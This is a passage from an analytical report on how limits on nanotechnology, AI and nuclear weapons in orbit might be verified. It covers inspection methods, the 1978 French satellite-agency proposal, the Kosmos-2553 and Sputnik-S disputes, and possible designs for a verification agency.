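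Howard himself raises the main verification problems but offers no answers. He asks how anyone could establish what research is for, who would separate defensive from offensive work, and how inspections could respect commercial confidentiality. In *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, Gsponer (2002) supports Howard's call for discussion but draws attention to new kinds of nuclear weapons.

### What an inspector could examine

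Altmann discusses how intrusive inspections would be but does not price them. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Cost | What the owner exposes | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object under a microscope | About $100,000 to several million dollars per instrument, and hours per sample | The recipe of a coating or the layout of a chip | Only if someone brings a sample back |
| Production equipment | Days of specialists' time at each site | Manufacturing methods | Still available on Earth |
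| Purchase records | Low: an auditor's time | Suppliers, customers and quantities | Still available on Earth |
| Effects in use | Low for an air sampler, high for a telescope network | Little from outside, more inside a crewed station | Available, but sometimes too late |

A microscope can measure particle size directly, but each image covers very little area. An electron microscope image fine enough to show a 50-nanometre particle might cover a square 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Covering one square metre of panel would take ten billion such images, or more than 300 years at one a second. A few images will reveal forbidden particles spread evenly through a coating, but 10,000 images have only a one-in-a-million chance of including a single tiny machine somewhere on the panel.

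The inspector would also need a piece small enough to fit in the instrument. Engineers often coat a small test piece alongside the real panel, and the owner could hand that over. The inspector would have to watch the coating process to be sure the two matched.

Production equipment is good evidence only for some products. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so a chip factory is hard to disguise. But a student can make gold particles about 20 nanometres wide by heating a gold salt with citrate in a beaker. Purchase records have a similar weakness, because an invoice for titanium dioxide may not give the particle size.

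After launch, inspectors can no longer examine the object under a microscope, but they can still inspect the factory and its records. The object also changes in low orbit, where single oxygen atoms from the upper atmosphere can strip tens of micrometres a year from unprotected plastic. If a capsule brought a sample back, the sample's surface might no longer match the one inspectors had approved.

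### Size, purpose or effect

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes", so the definition does not depend on size. The types and quantities that a member holds must fit a permitted purpose, as under the Biological Weapons Convention. Article 36, a British disarmament group, noted in a 2017 discussion paper that there is no agreed definition of a nano-weapon, but saw a strong argument that the chemical and biological bans already cover new nanomaterials that affect living things in similar ways. In the Carnegie Council's *New War Technologies & International Law*, the lawyer Kobi Leins likewise rejects the claim that there is no law on the subject.

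On the International Space Station's original solar arrays, a layer of silicon oxide about 130 nanometres thick protects the plastic backing from oxygen. A rule covering only layers thinner than 100 nanometres would exempt this one but catch one of 90 nanometres, although neither harms anyone. A rule based on purpose would allow both, but it would be harder to apply to a dark coating. SpaceX tried one on a Starlink satellite in 2020 to help astronomers, but darkening a military satellite would also make it harder to track. Here a rule on effects would work better than a rule on thickness or purpose, because telescopes could check a limit on brightness whatever the coating was made of or meant for.

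Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, writes in European Security & Defence's *Nanotechnology threats and prospects in the CBRN sector* (2025) that a nanoscale shell can turn a liquid poison into a fine powder, which may pass through protective clothing and defeat detectors designed for liquids and vapours. Nanoparticles can also clump into grains about 2,000 nanometres across, the right size to lodge in the lungs. A rule that covered only grains whose overall size is nanoscale would miss these clumps.

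A purpose rule would cover the poison in any form, but the same kind of particle can carry a medicine. As Kaszeta puts it, the difference is "dose and context". Quantity would help an inspector somewhat. If seven astronauts each took a milligram of a drug daily for 180 days, they would need about 1.3 grams, so a kilogram on board would call for an explanation.

The wording also has a gap. Altmann points out that a tiny device might damage cells mechanically, electrically or with heat, which may not count as "chemical action". He proposes that members agree to treat any damage by an agent smaller than a cell as chemical.

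A self-copying assembler the size of a bacterium would be more than 1,000 nanometres long, so a 100-nanometre limit on whole objects would not cover it, even though each of its parts was below the limit. Altmann's ban on small robots would probably cover it if it could move. Under a rule based on purpose, the owner could truthfully say that the machine made spare parts. But its purpose would matter little if one escaped machine could multiply as a microbe can.

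A rule on what the machine can do would fit better, such as a ban on any machine that can copy itself outside a sealed container. Inspectors could put one in a test chamber with raw materials and see whether it multiplied. If it did not, that would prove little, since the owner might have switched off the copying program. A stricter rule could require the machine to depend on an ingredient found only inside the container, which inspectors could test by withholding it. Rivals might resist even this access. Mark Gubrud, writing for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, argues that self-copying factories would make a confrontation between equals unstable because each side would feel pressure to start building weapons first.

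### How little anyone has written

Very little has been written about verifying limits on nanotechnology. Howard and Altmann made the most detailed proposals between 2002 and 2006, but neither tested an inspection method. Article 36 noted in 2017 that research on regulating nanotechnology had paid comparatively little attention to weapons. One reason may be that few nanotechnology weapons exist to study. Kaszeta found "scant evidence of nefarious activity", apart from an unproven claim about the poison used on Alexei Navalny. He proposed no verification measures.

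No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added an arms control verification method for nanotechnology. The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had working groups on AI and chemical forensics in 2025 (OPCW, 2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concentrates on AI. In mid-2026, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell collected nanotechnology policy news that included a US research budget and new boron materials.

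In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre announced two certified reference materials, titanium dioxide and barium sulfate, for more reliable testing of nanomaterials. They came from work on chemical safety, but inspectors could use them too. Laboratories in rival countries could measure the same reference powder before examining a suspect one, which would make it harder for either side to blame a disputed result on the other's instruments.

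## The agency itself: who judges the evidence and what follows

A verification agency could have up to four tasks: receiving declarations, collecting data, judging compliance and responding to violations. Judging compliance is separate from collecting data because two laboratories can agree on the size of a particle and still disagree about whether its owner broke a rule. Governments have handed much of the work of receiving declarations and collecting data to international organisations, but have kept most of the judging and responding for themselves.

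### What existing organisations may do

| Body | Receives declarations? | Collects data? | Who judges compliance? | What can it do about a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear material) | Yes | Yes, with inspectors, cameras and samples | A board of 35 governments, by vote | Cut off technical help and report to the UN Security Council |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | Yes | Yes, with inspectors and samples | Its member governments, by vote | Suspend a member's rights and refer the case to the UN |
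| Test-ban organisation in Vienna | Voluntary notices of large chemical explosions | Yes, from more than 300 monitoring facilities | Each government for itself | Nothing until the treaty takes effect |
| UN registry of space objects | Yes | No | Nobody | Nothing |

An IAEA inspector who finds that nuclear material is missing reports to the director general, who informs the board. The governments on the board then vote on whether the state broke its agreement. The OPCW gives its staff slightly more authority. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, a task they had previously left to a joint investigation with the UN.

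The test-ban organisation is the clearest case of an agency that collects evidence without judging it. Its stations detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, and it sends its data to every member. The 1996 treaty leaves the final judgement about any explosion to the members. The treaty has not taken effect because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

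None of these bodies can force a state to comply. In a serious case, each can only pass the matter to the Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France have vetoes.

### The satellite agency of 1978

On 25 May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed a UN reconnaissance agency, the International Satellite Monitoring Agency. It would have watched the Earth, not other spacecraft, but it is the closest governments have come to creating an international verification body that works from space. They argued mostly about who would control the evidence.

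In a memorandum to the General Assembly, the French Government (1978) proposed building the agency in three stages:

1. a centre to analyse pictures supplied by states with satellites;
2. receiving stations linked directly to those states' satellites;
3. satellites of the agency's own.

Any UN member could join the agency. An assembly of all members and a smaller, regionally balanced council would run it, and an arbitration committee would settle disputes. Compulsory and voluntary contributions would fund it, along with fees from states that used it to monitor a treaty.

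A state that suspected another of breaking an agreement could ask for an investigation, but the agency would need the suspected state's consent. If that state refused, the Security Council could take up the matter, subject to the veto. The two superpowers could already photograph other countries by satellite without permission, so the agency would have had less freedom to observe than they did.

In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea. The 18 abstentions came from the Soviet bloc and the United States (Dorn, 1987, *Peacekeeping Satellites*). A group of government experts met twice in Geneva the following year and gave its preliminary conclusions in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979). The group estimated that the agency would need pictures showing details of 3 to 5 metres to find large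 weapons and facilities, and of about half a metre to describe most types of weapon. Only a few national systems could take the sharper pictures.

The experts also found that satellites could not verify some treaties at all, such as the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, and could verify others only alongside other methods. They considered the three stages technically feasible and a way to control spending. They left the cost to a fuller study, published in 1983 as *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1983). *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986) reports the study's finding that even the most ambitious version, with four satellites, would cost well under 1 per cent of world arms spending each year. Governments then spent several hundred billion dollars a year on arms, so the cost could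 still have reached billions.

The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would struggle to agree on how to make decisions and who could see the data, and that analysts need other intelligence to interpret a picture. It also thought the parties to each treaty were best placed to verify it. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that was not tied to actual disarmament, and Cuba feared interference in its internal affairs. The American point about interpretation was good, and the UN's experts partly agreed with it. But both superpowers also stood to lose a monopoly, and Dorn thinks this is why they did not cooperate.

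In 1982 France asked the General Assembly to have practical arrangements drawn up. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions, but the Soviet Union, which had previously abstained, voted against it. In October 1983 the secretary-general replied that the Assembly would first have to decide on a process and a legal framework, which it never did. The design's fatal weakness was probably that its first stage depended on pictures from the two governments that did not want the agency. France meanwhile built the SPOT satellite with Sweden and Belgium and sold its pictures commercially. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, suggested reviving the agency with civil as well as military satellites, but no government took this up.

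### What commercial pictures have changed

An agency could now buy satellite images that it would have had to ask governments for in 1978. The company Planet photographs most of the world's land every day at a resolution of about 3 metres, and several companies sell images that show details of about 30 centimetres. The IAEA has used commercial images since the early 2000s. In 1992, European governments opened a centre in Spain to interpret satellite images for them, which is roughly the first stage of the French proposal on a regional scale.

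Private institutes now publish findings of this kind too. CafeF's *Phương Tây giật mình* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London examined pictures taken in June of a military site in Siberia. The institute judged that Russia might have begun deploying its new Sarmat missile there, but left open when the missile would be fully operational. Analysts outside government could not have attempted this in 1978. A treaty body would still have to decide whether such a tentative finding was enough.

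### Kosmos-2553 and the veto

Russia launched Kosmos-2553 on 5 February 2022 and describes it as a research satellite. US officials say it supports the development of a nuclear weapon but is not one itself, according to Tayyar's *قد يخرج عن السيطرة... قمر روسي نووي يُرعب أميركا*, which relays a Reuters report. Topky's *Šokujúca správa z Ruska*, a less reliable source, relays a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies believe the satellite carries a dummy warhead.

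The tracking company Slingshot saw signs that the satellite was tumbling but later thought it might have stabilised, according to TVNET's *Zemes orbītā pārstājis funkcionēt ar Krievijas militāro kodolprogrammu saistīts satelīts*. These observations did not establish the satellite's purpose.

On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution from the United States and Japan. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race* records that the draft would have affirmed every member's duty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. It would also have called on states to agree that compliance needs verification, according to Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024). More than 60 countries co-sponsored it, and the Arms Control Association's *States Should Affirm Support for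 Outer Space Treaty Despite Russian Veto* notes that it did not single out Russia. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that was following the rules would veto it.

Russia responded that the draft was politicised and too narrow, according to Lederer's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*. Russia and China had proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space, but it tied 7–7 with one abstention, short of the nine votes it needed. In May a separate Russian draft failed by the same count, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*.

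The veto does not prove that Russia has a bomb. Russia may have cast it because it wanted a wider ban, which it and China have promoted for years. The United States has opposed their draft treaty, partly because it thinks the draft has no robust means of verification. But Russia's preference for a wider ban would be a more convincing explanation if Russia had not blocked a text that asked states to accept the need for verification.

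### What is known in late 2026

In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon". It warned that virtually no countermeasures would be effective once the satellite was in orbit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December*. On 23 November German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected a launch before the end of the year. They called the satellite Sputnik-S and said that Russia had kept it, fully built, near Moscow for several years.

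Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, could not tell how likely the analysts thought a launch was or how confident they were, because the German stories do not preserve the original wording of the warnings. The stories say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. The Kremlin dismissed the reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). TechRadar's *Russia set to launch nuclear-armed 'Sputnik S' satellite* (2026) notes that there was no independent confirmation.

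Russia has also stopped declaring its military satellites to the UN. In *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, Gohd (2026) reports that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell noticed the change in Russian filings and announced it on 1 December. The first satellite left out was Kosmos-2600, launched in February. Russia cites a national law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UA.News' *For the first time in 60 years, Russia has stopped reporting* (2026), but the Registration Convention has no exception for military satellites. The loss is limited because the earlier entries mostly said only that a satellite served the Defence Ministry (Mondo, *Rusija prestala da prijavljuje vojne satelite UN*, 2026). Trackers can still see the objects and infer that an undeclared one is military, but they no longer have an official statement to compare with what they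 see.

A launch on 3 December showed how much suspicion such secrecy can cause. Russia's Defence Ministry announced that a Soyuz rocket had left Plesetsk with spacecraft for the military, but not how many there were or what they did. The Russian company Bureau 1440 then said they were its Rassvet communications satellites, according to Actualno's *Тайна военна мисия в Космоса* (2026), but other governments had only the company's statement as evidence.

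### What a finding would have changed

If an agency had sent an inspector to Kosmos-2553 and found no warhead, that would have cleared Russia of putting a weapon in orbit. It would not have contradicted the United States, which accuses Russia of *developing* one, because the Outer Space Treaty does not ban development and an inspection for treaty violations would not have tested that accusation.

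A dummy warhead containing depleted uranium would probably produce much the same neutron reading on Danagoulian's detector as a real weapon. The agency would therefore need to run Huber's second, closer test before accusing anyone. If it published the first reading alone, it could falsely accuse a nuclear power.

Sputnik-S is a different case because a warhead in orbit would clearly be a violation. Inspectors could do little before a launch unless Russia opened the building where the satellite is allegedly stored. After a launch, a finding would go to the Security Council, where Russia could veto any action. The agency would mainly help by persuading governments that distrust American intelligence. Thirteen members of the Council sided with Washington in 2024 without such a finding, which leaves China and states outside the Council that trade with Russia to persuade. Their reaction could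 matter a great deal, since Russia depends on them more than on the West.

### Iklé's question

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published *After Detection—What?* in Foreign Affairs. He argued that whether a violator gains depends on the political and military consequences of the violation, not just on whether it is detected. A government that plans to cheat will consider how its victims are likely to react. They may doubt the evidence, dislike what a response would involve or prefer to save the treaty. The violator can encourage these reactions by denying everything or by claiming that the other side cheated first.

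The record since then largely supports him.

| Case | The finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | The United States declared it a violation of the ABM Treaty in 1985 | Moscow denied it, admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| "Yellow rain" in South-East Asia | The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in 1981 | UN investigators could not confirm it, and many scientists attribute the samples to bee droppings |
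| North Korea | The IAEA board reported a breach in 1993 | The Security Council imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq | UN inspectors reported in early 2003 that they had found no revived nuclear programme | The United States and its allies invaded, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons |
| Syria | UN and OPCW investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017 | Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 |
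| Iran | The IAEA board found a breach on 12 June 2025 | Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency |

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the most encouraging case. The United States had leverage because Soviet leaders wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and American officials said they could not conclude one until Moscow dealt with the radar. But the Soviet admission came about six years after the radar's discovery, which would be far too slow for a weapon already in orbit. In the Iraqi case, governments ignored a correct finding. In the Iranian case, the finding came just before a war it did not cause, since Israel had planned its attack well before the board voted.

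Many of the specialists who met in Geneva in May 2026 would answer Iklé that the fear of discovery does much of the work, and that verification may be worth more as a deterrent than as a means of enforcement. A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose a government gains B from a violation, expects to be caught with probability p, and would then pay a cost C. It has a reason to cheat if

B > pC.

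With Huber's 37 per cent chance of discovery, the loss from being caught has to be at least 2.7 times the gain from cheating to deter a violation, but only about 1.1 times the gain if the chance is 90 per cent. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain discovery does not deter, which is Iklé's point. Russia must have known in November 2021 that everyone would see the debris from its anti-satellite test, and it went ahead. That test broke no treaty, though, so exposure presumably hurt Russia less than exposure of a nuclear weapon would.

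GCSP reports that participants wanted states to settle in advance what would follow a detected violation, including inspections, consultations, public disclosure and possible responses. This would raise C, or at least make it more predictable. Some also wanted to lower B by protecting satellites against radiation, placing constellations in higher orbits or preparing to replace lost satellites quickly. Others thought radiation protection would be too expensive for competing companies. One advantage of lowering the gain over creating an agency is that it needs no agreement with Russia.

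### Four possible designs

A full inspectorate would have its own staff and a right of entry, like the OPCW. Its most important rule would be the one for approving challenge inspections. The chemical convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects. Under the test-ban treaty, if it takes effect, an inspection will need 30 votes on a council of 51, so 22 members can block it by abstaining. The chemical convention's rule suits software and cell cultures better, because both can disappear while governments look for votes. The Geneva participants doubted that states would accept any international inspectorate.

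A data-sharing centre would collect and publish evidence but leave each government to interpret it, much as the test-ban organisation does. Governments would find it easier to join because the centre could not embarrass them by declaring them guilty. But it could not resolve a dispute like the one over Kosmos-2553, where the two sides disagreed more about the satellite's purpose than about the tracking data.

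Under state-to-state inspection, the parties inspect each other and draw their own conclusions. New START, for example, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. This works when two rivals have similar things to hide and to lose, but either can end it. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. And countries without satellites would have nothing to offer in exchange for a visit.

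The hybrid that received the most support in Geneva would combine governments' tracking data with commercial data, coordinated by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs or a new international body. Some participants worried that Russia or China would call an American-led effort rigged, and suggested giving neutral countries the observations or the inspection technology so they could reach their own conclusions. Participants also discussed how to introduce verification without reopening the treaty. Few thought a formal protocol feasible, and the most promising route may be for states to establish verification gradually through their own practice, until it becomes customary law.

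The hybrid is probably the best of the four for rules on behaviour, and it could start soon because most of the sensors already exist. It is much weaker for rules on objects, because a shared catalogue could show that an undeclared satellite had appeared, but not whether it held a warhead, a thousand AI chips or a sealed biological culture. For AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, states would have to add inspection before launch, which is the part of a full inspectorate they are least willing to accept.

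### One agency or several

A single agency for all three technologies would save a lot of effort at the launch site. One team could count a satellite's chips, swab its biology module and take a sample of its coating in one visit, under one set of confidentiality rules. With three separate agencies, the owner would have to host three visits and protect its secrets during each.

However, the single team would learn more about the satellite than any of the three would, and Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states resist inspection because of what inspectors could learn. A dispute over one technology could also stop inspections of the others. The biological weapons talks have shown that a few governments can hold up a body that decides by consensus, and a dispute over a germ laboratory should not prevent inspectors from counting chips. The technologies also need different experts and deadlines.

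The French plan of 1978 contains a reasonable compromise. Its agency would have served the members of each treaty, who would have decided together what it should monitor. A space agency could employ one launch-site team and let the members of each agreement decide what the team may examine and whether the results show a violation. The biological agreement could then survive if the AI agreement collapsed. States could also add technologies one at a time. Nanotechnology would probably come last, because nobody has yet written a nanotechnology rule specific enough for inspectors to check.

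### The commitments of 2026

Governments have made several political commitments on AI and space weapons, but none gives anyone a right to inspect a spacecraft. Raju reports that the UN working group on space weapons was due to resume in July 2026 and that it was unclear who would chair it. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee in late 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States objected because the resolution mentions the Russian and Chinese draft treaty, which leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

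In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, and China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An inspector cannot check a rule that exists only in one side's account, though either country could at least use the incident channel to ask about a satellite that behaved strangely.

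The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, comes closest to verification. Its signatories promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the Call sets no common limits on risk, so testers would have no agreed standard for judging a system. The Next Web reports that neither the United States nor China signed it. Those two countries are home to most of the companies that could put a large AI system into orbit.
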